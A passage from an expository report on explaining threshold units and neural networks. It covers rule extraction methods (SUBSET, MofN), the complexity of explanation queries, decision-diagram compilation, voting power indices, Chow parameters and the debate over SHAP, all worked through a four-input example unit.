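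Gallant's larger example is a fictional lemonade factory with eight unreliable instruments, including two hydrogen gauges. A rule such as "if one or both hydrogen gauges show a problem" would ignore the other instruments, which also react to a hydrogen fault. The trained network can diagnose the fault even when both gauges look normal, if the other readings fit. It scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, while always naming the most frequent answer scored 513. Its strength was that several weak pieces of evidence could substitute for one another, which an ordinary if-then rule expresses badly.

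### Searching for all the rules

Each of MACIE's rules justified a single conclusion. Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991) instead searched for sets of rules that would describe a whole trained network. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call these methods "subset" algorithms because they look for subsets of a unit's incoming weights that guarantee it will fire. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

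Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline. Their networks come from a program called KBANN, which translates a specialist's approximate rules into a network. Training then corrects the weights, and the extraction method turns the trained network back into rules. They assume that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. They also assume that training does not change what a unit stands for, so the new rules can keep the old names.

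SUBSET searches the positive weights first, for sets that reach the threshold. For each of these, it then searches the negative weights for minimal sets that would cancel the excess. Applied to the four-input unit, with ties counted as firing, it gives:

| Positive inputs on | Total | Negative inputs that would stop the unit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 3 | I1 alone, or I2 alone | I3 on, I1 off, I2 off |
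| I4 | 5 | I1 alone | I4 on, I1 off |
| I3, I4 | 8 | I1 and I2 together | I3 on, I4 on, I1 and I2 not both on |

The third row is necessary even though I3 or I4 alone can reach the threshold. Without it, no rule would cover B = (1,0,1,1), where the unit needs both positive inputs to overcome I1.

The number of subsets doubles with every added weight, so all such programs need limits. Limiting rule length is risky because some problems require long rules. In one of Towell and Shavlik's problems, even the lowest safe limit could have required considering more than 100,000 sets. Towell and Shavlik instead limited how many positive and negative sets SUBSET could find for each unit.

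The two limits cause different errors. If we kept only the first two positive sets in the table, the rules would miss B. If we kept only one negative set per row, the first rule could become "I3 on, I1 off", which wrongly predicts that the unit fires at (0,1,1,0), where its total is 1. The guaranteed-delay search of Marques-Silva and colleagues avoids examining useless subsets, but it cannot shorten the list of rules.

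### Counting conditions

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often repeated one pattern. In their small example, B, C and D have equal weights and E has the same weight with a minus sign. SUBSET finds four rules for the conclusion A:

- B, C and D
- B, C and not E
- B, D and not E
- C, D and not E

Together, the four rules mean that A holds if at least three of {B, C, D, not E} hold. This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 3 and N = 4. A rule that requires all of its conditions has M = N, and a rule that requires any one of them has M = 1.

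An M-of-N rule is a threshold unit whose weights all have the same magnitude. It replaces one ordinary rule for each way of choosing M of the N conditions, and it also gives short explanations of individual decisions. If the unit fires and k of the N conditions hold, the minimal sufficient sets are any M of those k, and the minimal flip sets are any k − M + 1 of them. When all four conditions in the example hold, any three fix the decision and changing any two reverses it.

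### The MofN algorithm

Trained weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, first makes them equal within groups. It has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** For each unit, repeatedly merge the two closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average.** Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. **Eliminate.** Remove groups that do not affect the unit's output.
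4. **Refit.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. **Extract.** Write each unit as a rule that counts how many conditions hold in each group and compares a weighted total with the threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Replace the weighted rule with plain M-of-N rules if five or fewer will do.

The paper's example has seven inputs: three heavy ones with an average weight of 6.1 and four light ones with an average of 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones total 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone total 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the light inputs never affect the result, and the rule becomes "2 of 3" heavy inputs.

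Another example shows the last step. A unit fires if 5.1 times the number of true inputs among {B, C, D, E}, plus 3.5 times the number among {X, Y, Z}, is greater than 10. This simplifies to three rules:

- 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- X, Y and Z

Written as ordinary rules, they would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 lines.

Clustering alone doesn't change the unit's function, and neither do the last two steps, which only rewrite the unit. Averaging can change the unit's output wherever the total is near the threshold. The exact part of elimination removes a group only if it cannot affect the output, whatever the other inputs are. The inexact part also removes any group that never made a difference on a training example, although it might on a new input. Refitting deliberately changes the function to correct errors from the earlier steps.

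The repair does not always work. A wider cutoff groups the four-input unit's weights as {3, 5} and {−4, −2}. Replacing the weights with their group averages, 4 and −3, and keeping the threshold at 3 gives the rule "3 of {not I1, not I2, I3, I4}". This rule is correct on 15 of the 16 inputs and fails on (0,1,0,1), where averaging lowers the total from exactly 3 to 1. Lowering the threshold to 1 would correct this error, but the unit would then wrongly fire on four other inputs, including C.

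### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to begin reading a gene. They used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long and coded as 228 inputs. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein. For this problem they used 1,000 sequences, each 60 nucleotides long.

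The biologists' starting rules recognised none of the 53 promoters because they required an exact match at every listed position, which almost no promoter has. In one region, three of the nucleotides each appear with a probability of about 0.85. If they varied independently, 61% of promoters would have all three, but 94% would have at least two.

On new promoter data, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules or those of three methods that did not use neural networks. On splice junctions, accuracy did not differ significantly among MofN, the networks and two of the other methods, but SUBSET was much less accurate.

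SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN needed fewer rules than the biologists had started with. It reduced the roughly 3,000 connections of a promoter network trained on all the examples to nine rules, several of which still had weights. One rule without weights required three out of five nucleotides. A shortened SUBSET list for the same network contained three rules that together amounted to "2 of 3" and a dozen that together approximated "3 of 7", but these patterns were hard to see in the list.

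Both methods also showed that the network had learned to ignore the starting rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. Extraction is useful for findings like this because a biologist can check them against other evidence.

Accuracy does not tell us whether the rules describe the network. For that, Towell and Shavlik measured how often the rules and the network gave the same answer on the training examples:

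| Problem | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The 99% must be slightly too high, since the overall figure cannot exceed both of the figures it combines.)

The last column matters most for explaining a mistake. When a promoter network misclassified a training example, the MofN rules gave the same wrong answer only one time in ten. The rules usually classified the example correctly, so they cannot explain why the network did not.

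The paper presents this partly as an advantage, arguing that extraction removes weak connections that had fitted accidents of the training data. Tests on two artificial problems support this argument. One was to recognise examples with exactly two of six properties, which takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, or the single rule "2 of the six, but not 3 of the six". The researchers deliberately damaged the starting rules and trained the networks on more and more examples. In all but one of the cases that the networks could learn, the MofN rules became completely correct with fewer examples than the network needed. But a rule that corrects a network's errors describes a more accurate classifier than the network that made the decision. Errors in approximating each unit can also build up from one layer to the next.

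### Looking for the nearest rule

We can also search the possible M-of-N rules for the one closest to a given unit. When inputs are +1 or −1, each rule corresponds to a weight template in which the N chosen inputs have weights of equal size p, positive or negative, and all other weights are zero. The constant is (1 + N − 2M)·p.

There are 393,660 such rules for ten inputs and more than 46 billion for twenty, because we can choose the inputs, their signs and M separately. We need to check very few of them. If we measure closeness by the sum of squared differences between weights, the best template for a given M and N always uses the N heaviest inputs, with their own signs, because swapping one for a lighter input would worsen the fit. The best template's constant also cannot have the opposite sign to the unit's, because replacing M with N + 1 − M would reverse that sign and improve the fit.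 This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

For the four-input unit, six templates remain, and the closest is again "3 of {not I1, not I2, I3, I4}". No M-of-N rule can match this unit exactly, because the unit fires on 6 of the 16 input combinations, and an M-of-N rule over up to four inputs can fire only on 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 11, 12, 14 or 15.

### When grouping costs nothing

The four-input unit does have an exact short description, but it needs two groups. If we remove the signs, the unit is a vote with weights 4, 2, 3 and 5 and a quota of 9. Put "I1 off" and "I4 on" in one group, with an average weight of 4.5, and "I2 off" and "I3 on" in another, with an average of 2.5. The output is then correct on all 16 inputs, and the unit fires in two cases:

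- both conditions in the first group hold
- at least one condition in the first group and both in the second hold

| Rule | Inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| I4 on | 12 of 16 |
| I4 on and I1 off | 14 of 16 |
| 3 of {not I1, not I2, I3, I4} | 15 of 16 |
| the two-group rule | 16 of 16 |

The earlier grouping failed because it kept positive and negative weights apart, which put I3 with I4 instead of with I2.

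Inputs do not need equal weights to be interchangeable. Suppose exactly one of "I1 off" and "I4 on" holds. Which one holds matters only if the other two conditions supply exactly 4 votes, because adding 5 then reaches the quota and adding 4 does not. The other two can supply only 0, 2, 3 or 5 votes, so it never matters. "I2 off" and "I3 on" are also interchangeable, because the choice between them would matter only if the first pair supplied 6 votes, and that pair can supply only 0, 4, 5 or 9. "I1 off" and "I3 on" are not interchangeable. If "I4 on" holds and "I2 off" does not, adding "I1 off" brings the vote to 9 and the unit fires, while adding "I3 on" brings it only to 8.

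## Which questions about a single unit are easy to compute, and which are hard?

We can confirm the two-group rule for the four-input unit by checking all 16 input patterns, but larger units have too many patterns to check. The greedy methods still find smallest sufficient sets and smallest flip sets quickly. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to tell whether a particular input ever affects the unit's output, or to count the patterns on which the unit fires.

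Complexity theory classifies questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with the length of their description. For a threshold unit, that length is the number of digits it takes to write down the weights and the threshold. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the yes/no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that we can check in polynomial time.
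- coNP contains the yes/no questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- #P contains the counting questions that ask how many such proofs there are.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other question in the class. Nobody has found such a method for a complete question in NP, coNP or #P, and most researchers believe none exists.

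| Question about one unit with 0/1 inputs | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the unit ever fire? | P |
| Is this set sufficient? | P |
| What is a smallest sufficient set? | P |
| What is a smallest flip set? | P |
| Is it true that this input never affects the output? | coNP-complete |
| On how many patterns does the unit fire? | #P-complete |

The first row only requires comparing U, the highest possible sum, with the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove the results for sufficient sets, flip sets and counting. The result for unused inputs follows from Bassan and colleagues' work on additive models. With 0/1 inputs, each function in an additive model takes only two values, so it can be written as a weight times its input, plus a constant. An additive classifier on such inputs is therefore a threshold unit.

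### Landing exactly one short

The easy questions depend only on the largest or smallest possible totals, which we can find by considering each input separately. The hard questions depend on which totals in between the weights can produce, so we have to consider the inputs together.

Without its signs, the four-input unit is a vote with weights 4, 2, 3 and 5 and a quota of 9. Suppose a fifth voter joins with one vote. This voter can affect the result only if some of the other four can total exactly 8, one short of the quota, which they can because 3 + 5 = 8. If we raise the quota to 14, the others have to total 13. They hold 14 votes in all, and none of them holds exactly one vote, so they can't total 13 and the fifth voter never affects the result.

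Checking whether an input ever affects a threshold unit's output is hard, because a fast method would also solve the NP-complete subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a target t. We can turn any list of positive whole numbers into a threshold unit by using the numbers as weights, adding an input of weight 1, and setting the threshold to t + 1. The added input affects the output exactly when some of the original numbers total t.

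Deciding whether a given input belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set is NP-complete, even though we can list these sets with only a short wait between them. The same construction shows that the problem is hard, because with every input on, the added input belongs to a minimal sufficient set exactly when some of the numbers total t.

Counting firing patterns is at least as hard. If we could do it quickly, we could subtract the count at threshold t + 1 from the count at threshold t to get the number of patterns with a total of exactly t. The four-input unit fires on 6 patterns at its threshold of 3 and would fire on 4 at a threshold of 4, so 2 patterns have a total of exactly 3.

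Barceló and colleagues study a more general version, in which some inputs are already fixed and we count the completions that make the unit fire. In their hypothetical example, a journal editor could use such a count to tell an author that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite it. The four-input unit fires for only 1 of the 8 patterns with I1 on.

Approximating the count is much easier. Barceló and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true number in polynomial time. This does not solve subset-sum, because a small percentage error in two large counts can be larger than the difference between them.

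### Counting with running totals

When the weights are small whole numbers, we can count exactly by tracking totals instead of patterns. In the table below, we add the four voters one at a time. Each entry is the number of ways to reach that total with the voters added so far.

| Votes | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
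| Start | 1 | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| Add "I1 off" (4) | 1 | | | 1 | | | | | | | | | |
| Add "I2 off" (2) | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | | | | | | |
| Add "I3 on" (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | | | |
| Add "I4 on" (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To fill in an entry, we add two numbers from the row above: the number of ways to reach the same total, and the number of ways to reach that total minus the new voter's weight. In the last row, for example, the entry for 9 is 2 because the first three voters can reach 9 and 4 in one way each. The entries from 9 upwards are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the unit fires on 6 of the 16 patterns. The table has no columns for 1 and 13 because no combination of voters reaches those totals.

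The work is proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute weights. For the unit with 20 weights of 1 and a threshold of 10, a table with 21 columns is enough to find that the unit fires on 616,666 of its 1,048,576 patterns. To test whether an input is unused, we build the table without it. The input is unused if the others can't reach any total that falls short of the quota by no more than that input's weight.

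This is consistent with the hardness results, because a very large number can be short to write down. Fifty weights of 20 digits each take only 1,000 digits to write, but their table could need 5 × 10^21 columns. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the numbers' values but not in their length. Bassan and colleagues suggest rounding a model's coefficients to make such questions manageable, but the answers are then exact only for the rounded model.

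### From the table to a decision diagram

We can also turn the table into an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph that tests the inputs in a fixed order. We start at the first node and, at each node, follow the edge that matches the tested input's value until we reach "fires" or "silent".

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes how to convert the table into a diagram. Each cell becomes a node representing the next input to test and the total so far. Both of the node's edges lead to the next row. If the input is 0, the total stays the same, and if it is 1, the input's weight is added. After the last input, each total leads to "fires" if it reaches the threshold and to "silent" if it does not. With whole-number weights, the diagram has on the order of nW nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute weights and the absolute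 threshold.

Different totals can share a node if the remaining inputs lead to the same decisions from both. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, built an algorithm on this idea. Suppose we test the inputs of the four-input unit in the order I4, I1, I3, I2, using the signed weights. After two tests, the total is 0 if I4 and I1 are both off and 1 if both are on. I3 and I2 can then add 3, 1, 0 or −2. From either total, the unit fires only if they add 3, so both cases can lead to node 4:

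| Node | Input tested | If off, go to | If on, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I4 | node 3 | node 2 |
| 2 | I1 | fires | node 4 |
| 3 | I1 | node 4 | silent |
| 4 | I3 | silent | node 5 |
| 5 | I2 | fires | silent |

On both paths to node 4, I1 and I4 have the same value, so exactly one of "I1 off" and "I4 on" holds. The two conditions are interchangeable, so the diagram does not need to record which one holds.

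We can count firing patterns by working up from the bottom. The unit fires for 1/2 of the completions at node 5, 1/4 at node 4, 1/8 at node 3 and 5/8 at node 2. The fraction at node 1 is the average of those at nodes 2 and 3, which is 3/8, or again 6 of 16.

Once we have a diagram, we can answer many hard questions in time proportional to its size. An input is unused if no node tests it, provided we have removed any node whose two edges lead to the same place. We can also check whether two classifiers agree on every input. Chan and Darwiche suggest using this to check whether rounding a classifier's parameters changes any decision, or whether an extra medical test could change a diagnosis. One of their classifiers diagnoses pregnancy from three tests and answers "yes" if the probability is at least 90%. It assumes a probability of 87% before testing, but any starting value from 68.4% to just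 under 97% would give the same decisions.

### How large the diagrams get

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm works for any weights, but its diagrams can grow exponentially. After k of n binary inputs, there are at most 2^k partial patterns. The decision can depend on the remaining inputs in at most 2^(n−k) + 1 ways, because raising the total so far changes this dependence only when one of the 2^(n−k) completions crosses the threshold. The first limit is small near the top of the diagram and the second is small near the bottom, so the size is at most on the order of 2^(n/2).

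Diagrams for classifiers with random parameters grew at close to this rate. With the best order tested, the average diagram grew from 51 nodes for 10 inputs to 50,100 for 30. Classifiers trained on real data often did better. One for congressional votes needed 396 nodes for 16 inputs. Another classified mushrooms from 22 features, most with several possible values, and needed 43,638 nodes to cover about 10^14 patterns.

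Shi and colleagues trained single units on handwritten digits with 256 pixels and rounded the weights. With that many inputs, the limit of 2^128 nodes is too high to guarantee that a diagram will fit in memory. Units that distinguished 0 from 1 labelled about 97.8% of test images correctly with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. A student presentation, *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025), reports a compiler that handles units with more than a thousand inputs and produces inner and outer bounds as it runs.

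Shi and colleagues also compiled small networks by converting each unit and combining the results into a more general kind of diagram. For one image that a network labelled 0, three white pixels were a sufficient set. They filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0.

They then compared two networks that distinguished the digits 1 and 2 with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2^256 possible images, the smallest flip set had 11.77 pixels for the first network and 3.62 for the second. (For the four-input unit, the same average is 1.25 inputs.) On test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61 pixels, so averaging over all possible images overstates how robust both networks are on real digits.

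Large weights can make a diagram large because they allow many different partial sums, which the diagram has to track separately. For example, suppose a unit compares two 10-bit numbers. The bits of the first number have weights 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512, the bits of the second have the same weights with minus signs, and the threshold is 0. The unit fires if the first number is at least as large as the second. A diagram that reads the whole first number before the second has to distinguish 1,024 cases halfway through. If it instead reads the bits in pairs, starting with the largest weights, three nodes per pair are enough, because the first pair that differs settles the comparison.

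A better order does not always help. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, cite a proof that some threshold functions require diagrams of exponential size. These functions must have very large weights, because otherwise a diagram with about nW nodes would be small. They also outline how to build an approximately correct diagram of polynomial size by merging nodes whose totals are close.

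### Adding products of inputs

Chubarian and colleagues study units that can also add products of inputs. One of their examples outputs 1 when

x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − x1·x2 − x3·x4 ≥ 2.

This is the family's rule from the start of this report, which no ordinary threshold unit can compute. If x1 and x2 are the parents, x1 + x2 − x1·x2 is 1 when at least one parent agrees. The other three terms do the same for the children, so the total reaches 2 only if at least one parent and one child agree.

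If a unit's weighted sum includes products of inputs, even the easiest question in the first table becomes hard. Deciding whether such a unit ever fires is NP-complete, because the best value for one input can depend on the values of others. Unless P equals NP, it is also impossible to estimate the number of input settings that make the unit fire to within a chosen percentage in polynomial time, since we could tell from the estimate whether that number is zero. The approximate diagrams remain small if the products link the inputs in a nearly tree-like pattern (a low "tree-width").

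### Trees, networks and continuous inputs

Barceló and colleagues compare single units with decision trees and with multilayer networks:

| Question | One unit | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest flip set | P | P | NP-complete |
| Number of firing patterns | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

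(Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions that would be in NP if we could get answers to other NP questions for free. Researchers believe that it is larger than NP.)

Counting is easy for a tree because every pattern ends at exactly one leaf, so we can add up the number of patterns at each leaf. Finding a smallest sufficient set is hard because the set must rule out every leaf with the opposite decision. For each of those leaves, it must include an input whose present value differs from the value the path to that leaf requires. This is the minimum hitting set problem, and a tree has no weights to rank the inputs by.

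A multilayer network can represent any logical formula, so checking whether the empty set is sufficient can amount to checking whether a formula always has the same value. Counting remains #P-complete for these networks even when their weights are small enough for the table of running totals to work on a single unit.

Bassan and colleagues find that the hard question of whether an input is unused becomes easy when inputs vary continuously. In an additive model made of smooth curves, an input is unused only if its curve is zero everywhere, apart from trivial cases such as a model whose output never changes. In the earlier vote with a quota of 14, the fifth voter never mattered because the others could not total 13. If they could cast fractions of their votes, they could reach 13, and the fifth voter would matter. Continuous inputs remove the gaps between reachable totals that make subset-sum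 hard.

### Conditions for a whole class

Some explanations apply to every case that receives a certain decision. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every such case must meet. Their *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (2026) studies conditions that guarantee the decision. In both papers, a condition can fix the values of inputs and require two inputs to be equal or different. For example, a bank's classifier might approve every applicant who has a stable job and whose answers to "existing debt?" and "good credit history?" are the same.

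For the four-input unit, "I2 off, I3 on, and I1 equal to I4" guarantees that the unit fires. To check this, we merge I1 and I4 into one input with weight −4 + 5 = 1. The total is then 3 or 4, and both reach the threshold. No condition of this kind, apart from the empty one, holds for all six firing patterns. If I1 had a weight of −6, "I1 off" would be necessary for firing.

Necessary and sufficient conditions are both easy to check for a single unit, because merging its inputs always produces another threshold unit. For decision diagrams, checking a necessary condition is easy, but checking a sufficient one is coNP-complete. Requiring inputs to be equal can link separate parts of a diagram and make it represent an arbitrary formula. For multilayer networks, both checks are coNP-complete.

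One open question about single units is how hard it is to check that a sufficient condition is as general as possible, meaning that no other sufficient condition covers all of its patterns and more. Calautti and colleagues show that this check is in coNP, but they do not know whether it is in P. Checking whether any sufficient condition covers a larger number of patterns is easy, and again relies on taking the heaviest weights first.

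### Computing time and human understanding

These results measure how computing time grows in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues use this as a formal stand-in for interpretability, but they do not claim it is the right definition, since most definitions refer to human judgement.

A model can be easy for a computer to analyze but hard for a person to understand, or the reverse. When the unit with 784 equal weights fires, a computer can find a smallest sufficient set almost instantly, but that set has 392 members. A person can read a decision tree with a dozen leaves in full, although finding smallest sufficient sets for trees is NP-complete.

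## Does a larger weight mean a more important input?

The four-input unit has absolute weights of 4, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that I4 matters most and I2 least. But the unit

−2·I1 − I2 + I3 + 2·I4 ≥ 1

gives the same output on all 16 input patterns, and here I1 weighs as much as I4, and I2 as much as I3. The unit −5·I1 − 2·I2 + 3·I3 + 4·I4 ≥ 2 also computes the same function, and its heaviest input is I1.

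### Different weights, same function

Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number never changes the output, but weights that aren't proportional can also give the same function. Bohossian and Bruck, in *On Neural Networks with Minimal Weights*, give the example of a unit with weights 1, 2 and 4, a threshold of 0 and inputs of −1 or +1. The first two inputs together contribute at most 3 in either direction, so the third always decides the output. The second input has no influence, even though its weight is half the third's. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 would give the same function.

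Bohossian and Bruck measure the size of a set of weights as the sum of their absolute values, and they look for the smallest size possible with whole-number weights. For the four-input unit, the size falls from 14 to 6. It cannot fall further, because every input affects the output, so no weight can be zero, and the weights of I1 and I4 must each be larger in absolute value than the weight of either I2 or I3.

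The prime implicants and the minimal sets for each decision depend only on the unit's outputs, so they are the same for every choice of weights that produces those outputs. The margin also depends on the weights themselves. Switching from the original weights to the smallest ones reduces it from 5 to 2 at A = (0,0,1,1) and from 1 to 0 at B = (1,0,1,1).

If an input can affect the unit's output, its weight has the same sign in every set of weights that computes the same function. For example, if switching the input on makes the unit fire for some setting of the others, its weight must be positive. An input that never affects the output can have a weight of zero or a small weight of either sign.

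The order of the weights is only partly fixed. Once we remove the signs, replacing a member of a winning coalition with a heavier voter never makes the coalition lose. A heavier input is therefore never less influential than a lighter one, but it may be equally influential, as I4 and I1 are. If one input is more influential than another, it is heavier in every version of the weights. For example, "I1 off" and "I3 on" are not interchangeable, so I1 always outweighs I3.

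Ratios between weights are an even weaker guide to importance. The Security Council's rule, with weights of 7 and 1 and a quota of 39, is the same as a rule with weights of 100 and 1 and a quota of 504.

The Council of the European Economic Community had a member whose weight gave it no influence. In 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Weights of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 with a quota of 6 would have given the same results.

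### Counting the cases in which an input is pivotal

The Banzhaf index measures influence without using the weights. It is the share of the settings of the other inputs in which an input is pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would reverse the output. (Some authors rescale the indices so that they add up to 1.)

The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, uses orders of the inputs instead of settings. We start from the setting least favourable to firing, (1,1,0,0), and move the inputs to their favourable values one at a time. In every order, exactly one input makes the unit start to fire. For example, in the order I4, I3, I2, I1, the votes rise to 5, 8 and 10, so I2 reaches the quota of 9. An input's index is the share of all orders in which it makes the unit start to fire.

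| Input | Absolute weight | Pivotal settings, of 8 | Banzhaf index | Decisive orders, of 24 | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 | 1/3 |
| I2 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/6 |
| I3 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/6 |
| I4 | 5 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 | 1/3 |

Both indices rate I1 and I4 as twice as influential as I2 and I3, but their ratios can differ in other cases. On the Security Council, a permanent member is pivotal in 848 of the 16,384 settings of the other votes and a non-permanent member in 84, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik ratio is about 105 to 1 because that index gives every coalition size the same total weight, and only permanent members are pivotal in the largest coalitions.

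Computing either index exactly is at least as hard as testing whether an input can affect the decision at all, but tables of running totals make exact computation practical when the weights are small whole numbers.

### The counts that identify a unit

In 1961, C.-K. Chow proved that n + 1 counts determine a threshold function of n inputs. The first count is the number of patterns on which the unit fires, and the others are the number of those patterns in which each input is on. The four-input unit fires on 6 patterns, with I1 on in 1 of them, I2 in 2, I3 in 4 and I4 in 5. No other function of four inputs, threshold or not, has the same five counts.

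To see why, suppose another function had the same counts. The patterns on which both functions output 1 add equally to both sets of counts, so they can be left out. This leaves one group of patterns on which only the unit outputs 1 and another on which only the other function does. The two groups are the same size, and each input is on equally often in both, so the unit's weighted sums have the same total in each group. But every sum in the first group reaches the threshold, and every sum in the second falls short of it. The totals can therefore be equal only if both groups are empty, which means the functions are the same.

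Different functions that are not threshold functions can have the same counts. For example, exclusive-or and its negation each output 1 on two patterns, and each input is on in exactly one of those two.

We can get the Banzhaf index from Chow's counts. I1 is on in 1 firing pattern and off in 5, a difference of −4. Its size is the number of settings in which I1 is pivotal, and its sign matches that of I1's weight. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) uses an equivalent form called the Chow parameters, in which inputs and outputs are −1 or +1 and averages replace the counts. For the four inputs, these averages are −1/2, −1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which are the Banzhaf indices with the signs of the weights.

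Chow's proof does not show how to find the weights. Electrical engineers tried rules of thumb in the 1960s, and voting theorists rediscovered the theorem in the 1970s. In voting, the task is to choose weights that give each member a desired influence. The first efficient algorithm with a guarantee appeared around 2011. A faster algorithm by De and colleagues takes approximate Chow parameters and finds weights that give the correct output on all but a chosen share of the patterns. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) covers the case where we know only some of the parameters.

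Whole-number weights up to 2 raised to a power on the order of n log n are always enough to reproduce a threshold function of n inputs exactly, and Håstad proved in 1994 that some functions need weights that large. De and colleagues show that weights on the order of √n are enough if we accept errors on a small fixed share of the input patterns. Much of the detail in a set of huge weights therefore affects only a small share of the patterns.

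Many functions need weights between the small and huge extremes. Bohossian and Bruck prove that for every even size from 10 to 32, there is a function of 10 inputs whose smallest possible size is that number. One function of size 26 has the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

### Scores for one decision

The indices describe the whole function. To score the inputs for one decision, the simplest method is to multiply each weight by the change in its input from a baseline. The scores then add up to the difference between the weighted sum at the input and the weighted sum at the baseline. At B, three baselines give these scores:

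| Baseline | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every input off | −4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| least favourable input, (1,1,0,0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| every input at ½ | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

I1 and I2 each score zero against only one of the baselines. The scores also depend on which version of the weights we use. With the smallest weights, the last row becomes −1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so I3 no longer scores higher than I2.

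SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of a vote. SHAP fixes the inputs at their present values one at a time, while the remaining inputs vary. An input's score is the change in the model's expected output when that input is fixed, averaged over all orders. For a linear model whose unfixed inputs vary independently, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this score as the weight times the difference between the input's value and its mean. The last row of the table shows the score for inputs that are on half the time.

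Unlike the weighted sum, the unit's 0/1 output is not linear. If we apply SHAP to the output at B, with each open input on half the time, the scores are −19/96, 25/96, 25/96 and 29/96. With every input open, the unit fires with probability 3/8. Fixing I1 first lowers the probability to 1/8, a change of −1/4. Fixing I1 last changes nothing, because I2, I3 and I4 already guarantee that the unit fires. Averaging I1's change over all orders gives its score of −19/96. The four scores add up to 5/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the initial 3/8. The scores depend only on the function the unit computes, so every version of the weights that computes this function gives the same scores.

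### The dispute over SHAP

At B, the minimal sufficient set is {2,3,4}, and the minimal sets that flip the decision are {2}, {3} and {4}. I2, I3 and I4 have the same role in these sets, and I1 appears in none of them. SHAP ranks I4 above I2 and I3 and gives I1 a substantial negative score. Researchers disagree about whether such differences are faults in SHAP.

Huang and Marques-Silva started the dispute with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. They show that SHAP can give an irrelevant input a nonzero score, rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, and give a relevant input a zero score.

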